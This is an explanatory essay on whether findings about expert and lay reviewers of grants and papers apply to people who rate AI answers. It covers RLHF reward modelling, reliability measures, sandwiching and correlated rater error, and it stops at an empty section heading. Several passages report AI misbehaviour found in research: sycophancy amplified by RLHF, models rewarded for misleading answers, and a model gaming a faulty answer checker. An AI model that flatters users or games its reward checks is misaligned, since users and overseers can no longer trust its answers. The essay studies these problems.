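# Reviewer expertise, rating reliability and non-expert raters of AI outputs

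## The question and the argument behind it

Developers of AI systems use human ratings to train and test their models. A rater is a person who scores, ranks or accepts a piece of work, here an AI system's answer. Many raters have no training in the subject of the answers they judge, and people who build and study these systems disagree about how much that matters. One argument draws on older research into how scientists review grant proposals and journal papers, and into how experts and laypeople judge the same work. The question is whether those findings apply to people who rate AI answers.

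In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked non-experts to judge which of two possible answers to a question was better. They recruited 192 participants through Prolific, a website where researchers hire people for online studies. Each participant got four questions: one from a surgery textbook and one each on contract law, the law of evidence and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants first gave their own guess as a probability. A random half then read an AI-written argument for each answer. All participants could question a chatbot, which they knew was usually but not always right, before giving a final probability.

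A medical question from another project shows the difficulty such a rater faces. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) collected AI-written answers and had experts mark the errors. One question describes a 37-year-old woman with a blood clot in her leg that has led to another in her lungs. Given her blood test results after two months of treatment, the reader must identify which clotting factor activates first in the pathway that her long-term drug targets. The language model gave an orderly account of anticoagulant drugs and chose factor X. A clinician rejected the answer because the model had overlooked one laboratory value, the patient's high prothrombin time. That result pointed to a different part of the clotting process, where factor VII comes first. Someone who does not know what prothrombin time measures would have little chance of noticing the omission by reading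 the answer.

In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence large language model-generated responses*, actual patients read answers to four questions about skin surgery from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and a professional society of surgeons, and said which was best. In *ChatGPT as a Source for Patient Information on Patellofemoral Surgery*, laypeople, doctors from outside orthopaedics and specialist knee surgeons all scored the same ChatGPT answers. Unlike the textbook question, these tasks have no answer key, so researchers can't work out accuracy, which is how often a rating matches the right answer.

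### How ratings train and test models

The best-known way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes its simplest form in four steps. Raters rank several outputs by some criterion, such as helpfulness. If more than one person ranked the same outputs, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority vote. They use the results to build a reward model, a second model that can score any output. Finally, they adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

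The usual rule for fitting a reward model to pairwise choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose that 60 out of 100 laypeople prefer the wrong answer to a surgical question. On that pair alone, the best fit scores the wrong answer higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.4, and further training then pushes the language model towards it. Taking a majority vote first makes this worse, because it replaces the 60 to 40 split with a single label favouring the wrong answer. A mistake that many raters share does more damage than random guessing, which would have split their choices about evenly and left the two scores nearly equal.

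Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly, but they depend on the raters just as much. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, warn that when people cannot judge outputs well, training may reward answers that only look good, including misleading ones. Developers may also be unable to correct for this later. According to *REALM* (2026), which deals with an earlier training stage where models learn from labelled examples, most developers take a majority vote and discard the record of who gave which label. Without that record, they cannot give the surgeon's label more weight than the student's.

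Ratings also serve as test results. A developer may report how often raters prefer one model's answers to another's, or what share of answers they accept as correct. When an AI judge replaces human raters, developers can use human ratings to check the judge. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a procedure in which developers first establish that human experts apply the written standard consistently, then compare the judge's verdicts with the labels the experts settled on for a set of held-out answers. The target is an F1 score above 0.70. F1 is high only when the experts confirm most of what the judge flags and the judge finds most of what the experts flagged.

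### Who the raters are

Crowd workers take short tasks through websites such as Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, recruited raters from a Prolific pool filtered for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. Other raters are generalists whom data companies train to work across many subjects. The Chinese news report *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026; roughly "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") describes how Scale AI, Surge AI and similar companies employed thousands of people to write what a helpful chatbot would say and to score its best replies.

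According to the same report, people in the industry came to worry that this sort of scoring had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be very useful. AI companies have since paid billions of dollars for professionals to write down, in detail, what counts as good work in their fields. Mercor, which recruits these professionals, says about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that platforms like Mercor place professionals, including doctors, lawyers and engineers, with AI labs to teach and grade models. The better-paid workforce also includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

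A rater can be a specialist on one task and a generalist on the next. The Chinese report follows a former journalist and content marketer, under the name Katya, who joined a Mercor project to write sample questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria. The project ended within days, and her next assignment was to rate conversations in which chatbot users, many of them apparently in Malaysia and Vietnam, seemed to be practising their English. It therefore makes little sense to classify raters permanently as experts or non-experts. A non-expert rater, or layperson, is someone without training or working knowledge in the field of the item being rated, so a surgeon rating an item about contracts is a layperson.

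### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Hiring specialists helps only as long as the specialists can tell when the model is wrong. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The term also covers the proposed solutions, which all aim to let people judge AI work that they could not judge well alone. In the simplest method, the rater questions the model in a chat. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Jain and colleagues prefer the name "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also suggest oversight of very many outputs. They use "rater assistance" to mean that an AI assistant helps a human rater by pointing out flaws or doing part of the checking.

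Such a method is hard to test, because if nobody can judge the model's work, nobody can tell whether the method succeeded. Bowman and colleagues get around this with a design called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which the model is already more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model. They can use any technique they like, but they can't get help from the experts or use anything the experts have already written. They stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded, and the experts then judge how well they did. If a method keeps passing this test, researchers have some reason to trust it later on tasks where no expert is good enough to check.

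Bowman and colleagues illustrate the design with medical advice. A large language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with much outdated research and uninformed talk from social media. A group of non-clinicians must get only appropriate advice from it, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. They might, for instance, ask the same question in many ways and accept only the answers that the model gives consistently and supports with reasonable-sounding evidence. Bowman and colleagues do not expect that to work every time.

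In sandwiching, Bowman and colleagues assume that the experts' evaluation is an upper bound on the quality of supervision anyone can give the model. In a simpler version, they replace the experts with an existing answer key, as Recchia and colleagues did with their surgery questions. In both versions, researchers mark the raters against a reference standard, which is the answer or label they treat as correct. The experiment measures how close laypeople come to that standard, but not whether the standard is right.

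### The transfer argument

An argument from research on reviewers to a conclusion about raters of AI answers, here called the transfer argument, needs five premises.

1. Reviewers with more expertise give more reliable ratings.
2. Laypeople fall short of experts for the same reason, namely that they know less about the subject.
3. Rating an AI answer is relevantly like rating the work in those studies.
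4. The help that raters get under scalable oversight does not make up the difference.
5. Expert judgement is a sound standard for the task.

The conclusion is that non-experts' ratings of AI answers will be unreliable because they lack expertise. A rating is reliable, roughly, when it depends on the work and not on who rated it.

Premise 1 is about people who all have some expertise. A biologist who reviews a proposal from outside her speciality is still a scientist and has probably written proposals herself. Premise 2 extends the comparison to people who have never read a proposal, and it depends heavily on the words "for the same reason". Laypeople might differ from experts because they know less, but also because they care about other things, such as whether they can follow the answer, or because they spend less time on it. In the last two cases, teaching them the subject would not bring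 their ratings into line with those of experts.

Premise 3 has some merit, because a reviewer and a rater both have to judge technical prose whose author may know more than they do. But a grant reviewer scores a long document about work that hasn't been done yet, while a rater of AI answers often picks the better of two short texts, sometimes on a question with a known answer, which should make the rater's job easier. However, developers train models on earlier ratings, so the answers may already suit raters' tastes, and this could make errors harder to spot than in an ordinary manuscript.

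Premise 4 needs separate evidence because studies of unaided raters cannot show how help would affect them. An assistant could explain to the layperson what prothrombin time measures, and that might be all the layperson was missing. But the assistant could also explain it wrongly, and in a sandwiching experiment the assistant is the system whose reliability is in doubt.

Whether premise 5 is true depends partly on what the developers want from a rating. Coyne distinguishes several roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the best rater is the one who most often decides as the designers would. They may supply evidence about a fact, which usually requires some knowledge of the matter. Or, as a representative sample of the public, they may have a kind of authority to settle how the system should behave, and a specialist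 has no special standing in that role. The clotting question clearly calls for evidence about a fact. It is much less clear that surgeons alone should decide whether an answer about surgery should dwell on rare complications or reassure the patient. Even some factual tasks are contested, meaning that qualified experts often give different verdicts, so a layperson who disagrees with one expert may agree with another.

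### Why the answer matters

If the transfer argument holds, AI labs need specialists for every field in which their models give answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) already takes this position for safety-critical testing. It calls expert annotation "non-negotiable" for evaluating medical advice, and it lists experts as highly consistent and crowds as variable. But it accepts that a crowd with strict quality control is often the only feasible way to collect preferences on a large scale. This compromise is uneasy because the same model could be trained on laypeople's preferences and then have its medical answers evaluated by doctors.

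Cost explains much of the compromise. Clinicians who reviewed medical answers for *FindTheFlaws* reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. PYMNTS found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, and at that rate one such judgement would cost about $190. Recchia and colleagues paid each of their Prolific participants £18.16 for four questions and some further tests. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore has to ration expertise. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) recommends reserving it for difficult cases and having language models do most of the labelling.

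If premise 4 is false, and help makes up the difference between generalists and experts, then generalists with a good assistant may be good enough, and labs could cover many more fields for the same money. The question also matters to researchers who work on scalable oversight, because they want a method that still works when a model outperforms the best experts and there is no better rater to hire. If help cannot bring a layperson up to the level of a surgeon, it is harder to believe that it will let a surgeon supervise a system that knows more surgery than she does.

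If premise 5 failed, both camps would have a problem. A lab that replaced its crowd workers with surgeons would still have to decide which surgeons to believe, and a reward model trained on one group's verdicts might score badly when judged against another's. Researchers who test assisted laypeople would have the same problem, because they measure success by how closely the laypeople match the experts.

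Failures earlier in the argument have a more limited effect. If expertise does little to make grant reviews more reliable, or if reviewing a grant is too unlike rating a chatbot, the research on reviewers doesn't support the conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true. Laypeople might be poor judges of AI answers for reasons that never come up in peer review, and only studies of people rating AI answers could show that.

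## What it means for ratings to be reliable

The transfer argument begins with the premise that reviewers with more expertise give more reliable ratings. Researchers measure reliability in several ways, and the same ratings can look excellent on one measure and poor on another. Agreement, inter-rater reliability and severity are distinct from one another and from accuracy. Agreement is how close different raters' scores are for the same item. Inter-rater reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than from who rated them. Severity is a rater's tendency to give lower scores than others for the same work.

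The invented scores below show that ratings can be strong on one of these properties and weak on another. Three experts and three laypeople score four AI answers for correctness, from 1 to 5. Answers A and B are mostly right. C and D contain serious errors but sound confident, and the laypeople judge by tone.

| Answer | Correct score | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Experts' average | Each of the three laypeople |
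|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The laypeople agree perfectly but are two points off on every answer. No two experts give the same score to any answer, but their average is always correct. Expert 3 is harsher than the other two, averaging 2.0 compared with their 3.5. If a score of 4 or 5 means accepting the answer, Experts 1 and 2 judge all four answers correctly, Expert 3 rejects all four and so gets two right, and the laypeople get none right.

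Averaging removes the experts' error but not the laypeople's. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected* gives the rule that explains this. For any group of estimates, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their estimates. On each answer the experts' errors are +1, 0 and −1 in some order, so their average squared error and their variance are both 0.67, and the error of the average is zero. The laypeople's average squared error is 4 and their variance is 0, so the squared error of their average is still 4. The experts gain because their errors fall on both sides of the correct score. Heavily correlated judgements tend to fall on the same side of it, according to *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, so even a large crowd gains little from averaging them.

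### What the common measures show

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same score. It is 100% for any two laypeople in the table and 0% for any two experts. The result depends heavily on how fine the scale is. If the scores are converted to accept-or-reject verdicts, Experts 1 and 2 agree on all four answers, and each agrees with Expert 3 on two.

Real grant reviews show the same sensitivity. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* applied a hypothetical funding threshold of 2.0 to reviewers' scores, on a scale where 1.0 is best. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones, even though their scores were further apart for the poorer applications. Two reviewers who give 3.0 and 4.0 would agree to reject an application, but the same one-point gap would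 make them disagree if their scores were 1.5 and 2.5, on either side of the threshold.

Cohen's kappa corrects percent agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often raters would agree if each kept the same mix of verdicts but handed them out at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In the table, Expert 1 accepts half the answers and Expert 3 accepts none, so they would agree half the time by chance. Their actual agreement is the same, so their kappa is 0. Any two laypeople have a kappa of 1. Basic kappa also counts a small difference in scores as a complete disagreement. On the five-point scores, Experts 1 and 2 have a kappa of −0.33, although they are never more than a point apart and their verdicts have a kappa of 1.

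Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, allows for missing ratings and can take the size of each disagreement into account. For numerical scores it is

α = 1 − (average squared difference between scores for the same item) / (average squared difference between any two scores in the data).

The two averages for the experts are 2 and 3.64, which gives an alpha of 0.45. The laypeople never differ on an answer, so their alpha is 1.

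The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the usual measure of inter-rater reliability in research on reviewers. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, define it as

ICC = variance between proposals / (variance between proposals + variance within proposals).

They calculated a single-rater ICC of 0.26 from 23,414 reviews for the Austrian Science Fund, so about a quarter of the variation in scores came from differences between proposals. In the invented table, the experts' scores have an estimated variance of 1 between answers and 1 within them, which gives an ICC of 0.50. The laypeople's ICC is 1. This simple form of the ICC counts Expert 3's severity as unreliability. Another form, which ignores constant differences between raters, gives the experts 0.79.

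The average deviation index (AD) measures disagreement as the average distance between each rater's score and the mean score for that item, in the units of the rating scale. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, chose it as their main measure because it is easy to interpret and does not depend on how much the items differ. In the table, the AD is 0.67 for the experts and 0 for the laypeople.

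All five measures give the laypeople a perfect result, because none of them uses the column of correct scores. So a study showing that experts agree with each other more or less than laypeople do cannot, on its own, show which group to trust. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and AI judges, accounts for this by allowing that whenever judges agree, the label may be right or the judges may share a bias.

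### Why similar items lower the ICC

Suppose the experts had scored only answers A and B, giving them the same scores as before. Their AD would still be 0.67, but the ICC would drop from 0.50 to zero because A and B have the same average score, which leaves no variation between answers to detect. (The formula gives −0.50, but standard methods report zero because a variance cannot be negative.) Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

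One of the best-known results on peer review is disputed. Pier and colleagues (2018) ran a mock review of 25 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had already funded. From 83 ratings they estimated an inter-rater reliability of zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14, and concluded that there was "no agreement among reviewers". A later article cited the study to support the view that peer review is completely arbitrary.

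Erosheva and colleagues replied that the choice of proposals could explain the reliability estimate of zero. Funded proposals are mostly good, so their quality varies less than that of all submissions. With only a few reviewers per proposal, the standard estimate can also be exactly zero even when the true value is higher. They analysed 2,076 NIH applications and 72 reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Both sets covered the full range of quality, and both gave reliabilities above 0.6. When they kept only the top proposals from the same data, estimates of zero became quite plausible.

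The reply undermines the claim that reviewers score at random. But funders often have to choose among strong proposals, and which reviewers score those proposals may well decide the outcome. Hesselberg and colleagues argue that a process is unreliable if a plausible change of reviewers would reverse its decisions, whether or not range restriction is the cause.

The Foundation Dam, one of four Norwegian funders in the study, had both the lowest average deviation, 0.54 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the lowest single-rater ICC, 0.18. Its reviewers gave similar scores, but its scores also had the narrowest spread, with a standard deviation of 0.84, so the differences between applications were small even compared with the reviewers' modest disagreement. Ratings of answers from a single strong AI model could also combine low deviation with a low ICC if nearly all the answers are good.

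### Three kinds of noise

A low ICC does not show why raters differ. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* (2021) defines noise as unwanted variation in judgements and divides it into three kinds, which Hesselberg and colleagues apply to reviewers. Level noise comes from some judges being consistently harsher than others. Pattern noise comes from the combination of judge and case, as when one reviewer is harsher than her peers on quantitative proposals and another on qualitative ones. Occasion noise is the difference between the scores the same person would give the same work on different days.

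Expert 3's low scores in the table are level noise, also called differences in severity. Expert 1 prefers answer A to B while Expert 2 prefers B to A, which could be pattern noise or occasion noise. Both experts would have to score the answers again on another day to show which it is.

Some evidence suggests that people who rate AI answers do not have firm preferences. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 Prolific participants pick the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected, labelled as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and some praised the response they had just rejected. Wu did not ask anyone to rate the same pair twice, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of occasion noise.

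Level noise matters much less when raters compare answers than when they score them. Expert 3 scores both A and C one point too low, so she still prefers A. All three experts score each good answer above each bad one. A developer who asked them only to choose between a good answer and a bad one would see perfect agreement and accuracy, even though the experts never gave the same score. Research showing that experts are severe therefore matters little for raters who pick the better of two answers, but it does matter for raters who accept or reject answers one at a time.

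### How many raters are enough

Averaging over more raters reduces all three kinds of noise. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If the single-rater ICC is r, the reliability of the average of n raters is

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Averaging ratings makes them more reliable because it leaves the variance between items unchanged but divides the variance within items by n, the number of raters. If the single-rater ICC is 0.20, averaging three raters gives an ICC of 0.6/1.4 = 0.43. Averaging twelve gives 2.4/3.2 = 0.75, which researchers commonly treat as the threshold for good reliability. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that Dam, with an ICC of 0.18, would need 14 reviewers per application to reach that threshold. The experts in the table, with an ICC of 0.50, need only three.

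The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent. If raters share an error, their scores rise and fall together for a reason unrelated to quality, and the ICC counts this as a difference between the items. The laypeople in the table have a single-rater ICC of 1, so by this formula one of them would be enough.

A second formula makes the cost of shared error visible. Suppose that each rater's error has variance σ² and that any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in the average of n ratings is then

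σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

We can model each rater's error as the sum of a part shared by all raters, with variance ρσ², and a part independent across raters, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging the ratings of n raters divides the variance of the independent part by n and leaves the variance of the shared part unchanged. At ρ = 0.3, averaging ten raters reduces the error variance from σ² to 0.37σ², and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.307σ², but adding more raters can't reduce it below 0.3σ².

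By the same arithmetic, a group of n raters is worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent raters. As the group grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.3 even a very large group is worth only about 3.3 independent raters. Even with independent raters, detecting a small difference between two models takes many judgements. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, estimates that it takes about 730 judgements to detect reliably that people prefer one model to another 56% of the time. Lee calls such figures a best case, because any dependence between the judgements makes detection harder.

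The best measurements of this overlap come from AI judges, because researchers can easily give the same items to many of them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other, and scored their answers against the majority label from 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli's figures for human annotators were higher, at 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three sets of questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that ten AI judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

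Nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who rate answers for RLHF, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They point out that many raters work for the same vendors under the same conditions, and they show that even a modest correlation would matter. For illustration, they assume 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Those raters would provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

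### Random and shared error in training labels

Training a reward model is also a kind of averaging, since the model fits one set of scores to many raters' choices. If 80% of careful raters would prefer the better of two answers, and one label in five then flips at random, the share of labels favouring the better answer falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores shrinks from ln(80/20) ≈ 1.39 to ln(68/32) ≈ 0.75. The better answer still scores higher, and with more labels the developer can estimate the smaller gap as precisely as she likes.

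Shared error, a mistake that many raters make in the same direction, does not average out. Most laypeople got the surgical question wrong, and hiring a thousand more like those in the table would only make the wrong result more certain. The reward model may also learn that a confident tone earns a high score and apply this to answers nobody has rated.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider how distressing working conditions might push some raters towards answers that offer immediate emotional support. If a fifth of the labels come from distressed raters, and distress raises their chance of choosing such an answer by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. This changes the reward gap by only about 0.12, but the next stage of training can magnify the effect because it multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away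 from the original model. With λ at 0.1, the odds more than triple. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and have no direct evidence that raters' distress has affected any particular model.

The theory is firmer for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) assumes unlimited preference data, which eliminates random error. It proves that if raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and favour, on average, answers that agree with the user, the reward model will also score those answers higher on average. The raters' preferences are averaged as log-odds, so a few very strong preferences for correcting the user can outweigh many mild ones for agreeing.

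They also tested existing public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they compared the scores of 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Generating more responses and keeping the highest-scoring one made the result more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. This fits the theory well, but the researchers started from finished reward models and did not trace the models' preferences back to particular raters.

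To see which labelling errors do most harm, Wu swapped labels in a public set of human preferences and trained two reward models of different sizes on the result. When the swaps were random, it took about 16% of the labels to halve the average gap between preferred and rejected answers in the smaller model, and about 33% in the larger one. The share of pairs that the models ranked correctly changed much less, so the usual accuracy test would hardly have revealed the damage. Wu then chose which 30% of the labels to swap. Swapping labels on the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, but swapping the same number on the clearest pairs left most of it intact. The harm from patterned errors therefore depends largely on which comparisons are mislabelled.

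Wu's swaps did not favour any particular kind of answer, whereas shared error would. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) comes somewhat closer to testing shared error, using a model that predicts human ratings from the scores of several AI judges. In simulations, raters who consistently scored up to two points too high or too low did more damage than raters whose scores varied at random, and raters who used only part of the scale did more still. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), by contrast, "systematic shift" means moving each label one step up or down with equal probability. These errors largely cancel, so they reveal little about mistakes that everyone makes in the same direction.

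The cleanest comparison uses automatic checkers instead of human raters. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained language models on arithmetic and deliberately introduced faults into the program that marked the answers. Random mistakes slowed learning but barely affected the final result. A fault that made the program reject correct answers in a certain format had the same effect, because the model learned to avoid the format. But when the program accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write what looked like computer code with an arbitrary number at the end, and its true score fell almost to zero.

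*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such faults and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. But random error can also do harm. In one of the studies, a model's performance collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped. All this evidence concerns automatic checkers, and human raters are less predictable. Still, if laypeople regularly take a confident tone as a sign of correctness, that tone could have the same effect in training as the word "python", since a language model can easily produce it whether or not the answer is right.

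## Reviewer expertise in grant and journal review

Hesselberg and colleagues analysed records from four Norwegian research funders and found slightly lower agreement among specialist reviewers than among less specialised ones. Before the analysis, they had predicted that specialists would agree more, which is what we should expect if expertise makes reviewers more reliable, as premise 1 holds.

### Specialists at four Norwegian funders

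The records contained 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications from 2013 to 2024. The researchers could measure disagreement only where at least two reviewers of the same type had scored an application. That requirement, missing data and some smaller exclusions reduced the sample to 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications. The Research Council of Norway supplied 84% of them. The average deviation among reviewers of the same type was 0.570 points on the funders' 1-to-7 scale.

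The records distinguish three types of reviewer. Panel members score many applications, including some outside their own fields. Depth reviewers take more responsibility for an application and examine it more closely. External experts also review in depth, and the funder picks them for their knowledge of the application's subject. The statistical model had one term for specialist knowledge, which applied only to external experts, and another for in-depth review, which applied to both external experts and depth reviewers. Specialist knowledge increased disagreement by 0.088 points, or 15% of the average, and in-depth review reduced it by 0.032 points, or 6%. Adding the two terms gives the difference between an external expert and a panel member.

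| Type of reviewer | Specialist knowledge | In-depth review | Difference from panel members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel member | – | – | 0 |
| Depth reviewer | – | −0.032 | −0.032 |
| External expert | +0.088 | −0.032 | +0.056 |

These differences are small on a seven-point scale. Reviewers disagreed by 0.072 points more in the humanities than in mathematics and the natural sciences, a larger gap than the one between external experts and panel members. Hesselberg and colleagues suggest that experts may be more aware of questions on which informed people legitimately differ. They also conclude that reviewers' time and effort reduce disagreement more dependably than their subject knowledge does.

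That conclusion is plausible, but the data can't establish it because the funders matched reviewers to applications. External experts may have received the most complex applications, on which any group of reviewers would have disagreed.

The measure of disagreement also depends on how many people score an application. If reviewers' errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, a score's typical distance from the average of all n scores is proportional to σ√(1 − 1/n). Going from two reviewers to three raises that distance by 15%, as much as the estimated effect of specialist knowledge, even if the reviewers are equally consistent. The model did not include the number of reviewers, so a difference in group size between external experts and the others could have enlarged the effect or hidden part of it.

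The study also does not show whether specialists have lower inter-rater reliability, because the researchers calculated it only for panel members and depth reviewers. Specialists who use more of the scale could disagree by more points and still be better at separating strong applications from weak ones.

Differences in what experts focus on may explain little of their disagreement. *Peer reviewer topic choice and its impact on interrater reliability* (2022) found, from Science Foundation Ireland's review forms and a survey, that reviewers emphasise different topics and file the same topic under different criteria. But in a simulation, even strong differences of this kind barely affected inter-rater reliability. If the simulation is realistic, the extra disagreement among specialists must come mainly from how they judge a proposal's features, not from which features they discuss.

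### Closer expertise, lower scores

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, assigned grant proposals to reviewers at random, which a funder would normally never do. They redesigned the first stage of a competition at an American medical school for research on diseases of the endocrine (hormone) system, which attracted 150 proposals averaging about six pages. They recruited 142 of the school's faculty and gave each a random set of 15 proposals, producing 2,130 pairs of evaluator and proposal. About a third of the evaluators had published on these diseases, a third had not but had written papers with someone who had, and a third had done neither. The evaluators scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was scoring it.

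The researchers used keywords to measure how far each evaluator's expertise was from each proposal. Librarians label biomedical articles with terms from a fixed vocabulary, and a trained librarian labelled the proposals in the same way. The researchers then represented each proposal and each evaluator's published work as a list of numbers, with one entry for each term. The angle between two lists is small when they share many terms. They ranked all evaluator-proposal pairs by this angle, from closest to most distant.

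Evaluators who had not published on endocrine disease gave scores 0.37 points higher, on average, than those who had. The effect was larger on the keyword measure. Scores rose by 1.10 points from the closest evaluator-proposal pairs to the most distant, or by 0.86 when the researchers compared only each evaluator's own scores for different proposals. Because evaluators received proposals at random, the closeness of the match must have caused the difference.

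Expertise did not bring the scores closer together. If less expert evaluators only judged quality less precisely, their scores should have had the same average but a wider spread. Boudreau and colleagues let the spread in their model vary with the distance between evaluator and proposal, and estimated that it was 21% smaller for the most distant pairs than for the closest. The standard error was 17 percentage points, so the true difference could well be zero, but the spread for the most distant pairs is unlikely to be more than about 12% wider. On this evidence, closeness to the subject makes reviewers more severe but has little or no effect on how well they agree with each other.

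Boudreau and colleagues attribute experts' severity to the faults they notice. A proposal's merits are often plain to any scientist because its authors advertise them, but problems with feasibility or correctness are harder to see. Knowing the methods well therefore helps a reviewer find faults more than it helps them find merits. Similarly, the clinician who rejected the orderly answer about clotting factors saw a fault that a less expert reader could miss.

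The results fit less well with professional rivalry, another possible reason for experts' harshness. Only proposals very close to an evaluator's own work would threaten that work, so rivalry should lower scores sharply for those proposals, but scores changed steadily across the whole range of distances. The effect was also about the same for senior and junior evaluators, and for novel and conventional proposals.

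Still, nobody counted the faults each evaluator noticed, so the explanation rests on the pattern of scores. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a trial at the *British Medical Journal* in which reviewers who used a self-taught training package identified more errors in manuscripts and recommended rejection more often. The improvement did not appear to last. The trial tested training rather than expertise, so its support for the explanation is indirect, but it suggests that people who become better at finding faults also become harsher.

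### The same effect outside the experiment

Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson looked for the effect in ordinary grant review in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*. They analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications that the American Institute of Biological Sciences had handled for another organisation between 2009 and 2012. Two reviewers scored each application independently, without discussing it. The reviewers knew who the applicants were and rated their own expertise from 1.0 (highest) to 5.0.

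Reviewers with more expertise were again harsher. The expected score differed by 0.84 points on a five-point scale between the most and least expert reviewers in the data. This result is observational, because the institute recruited reviewers for their expertise, and it relies on reviewers' own ratings of their expertise. It still agrees closely with the experiment, which measured expertise differently and concealed the applicants' names.

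Other evidence points in the opposite direction. Boudreau and colleagues discuss a 2015 study by Danielle Li of NIH grant committees, which found that applicants with citation links to committee members were more likely to get funding. Canadian data don't show the severity effect either. In *Does reviewing experience reduce disagreement in proposals evaluation?*, Seeber, Vlegels and colleagues note in their survey of earlier research that Canadian reviewers gave lower scores to applicants from a different scientific domain. The difference was only 0.07 points on a scale that runs up to 4.9, and "domain" meant a broad category such as biomedical or clinical research, which is a poor measure of whether a reviewer knows the subject of a particular proposal.

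The American and Canadian committees knew the applicants' names, but so did the reviewers Gallo and colleagues studied, so names alone can't explain the conflicting findings. Committee discussion might, because a member who knows an applicant's work can speak up for it. Gallo and colleagues also found that expertise had less effect on the scores senior reviewers gave and on the scores senior applicants received. They suggest that reviewers who know an applicant's record may use it to excuse weaknesses in the proposal. If they are right, experts in ordinary review notice more faults because they know the subject, but are also more forgiving because they know the applicants. The medical school's experiment measured the first effect without the second.

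### How much disagreement severity explains

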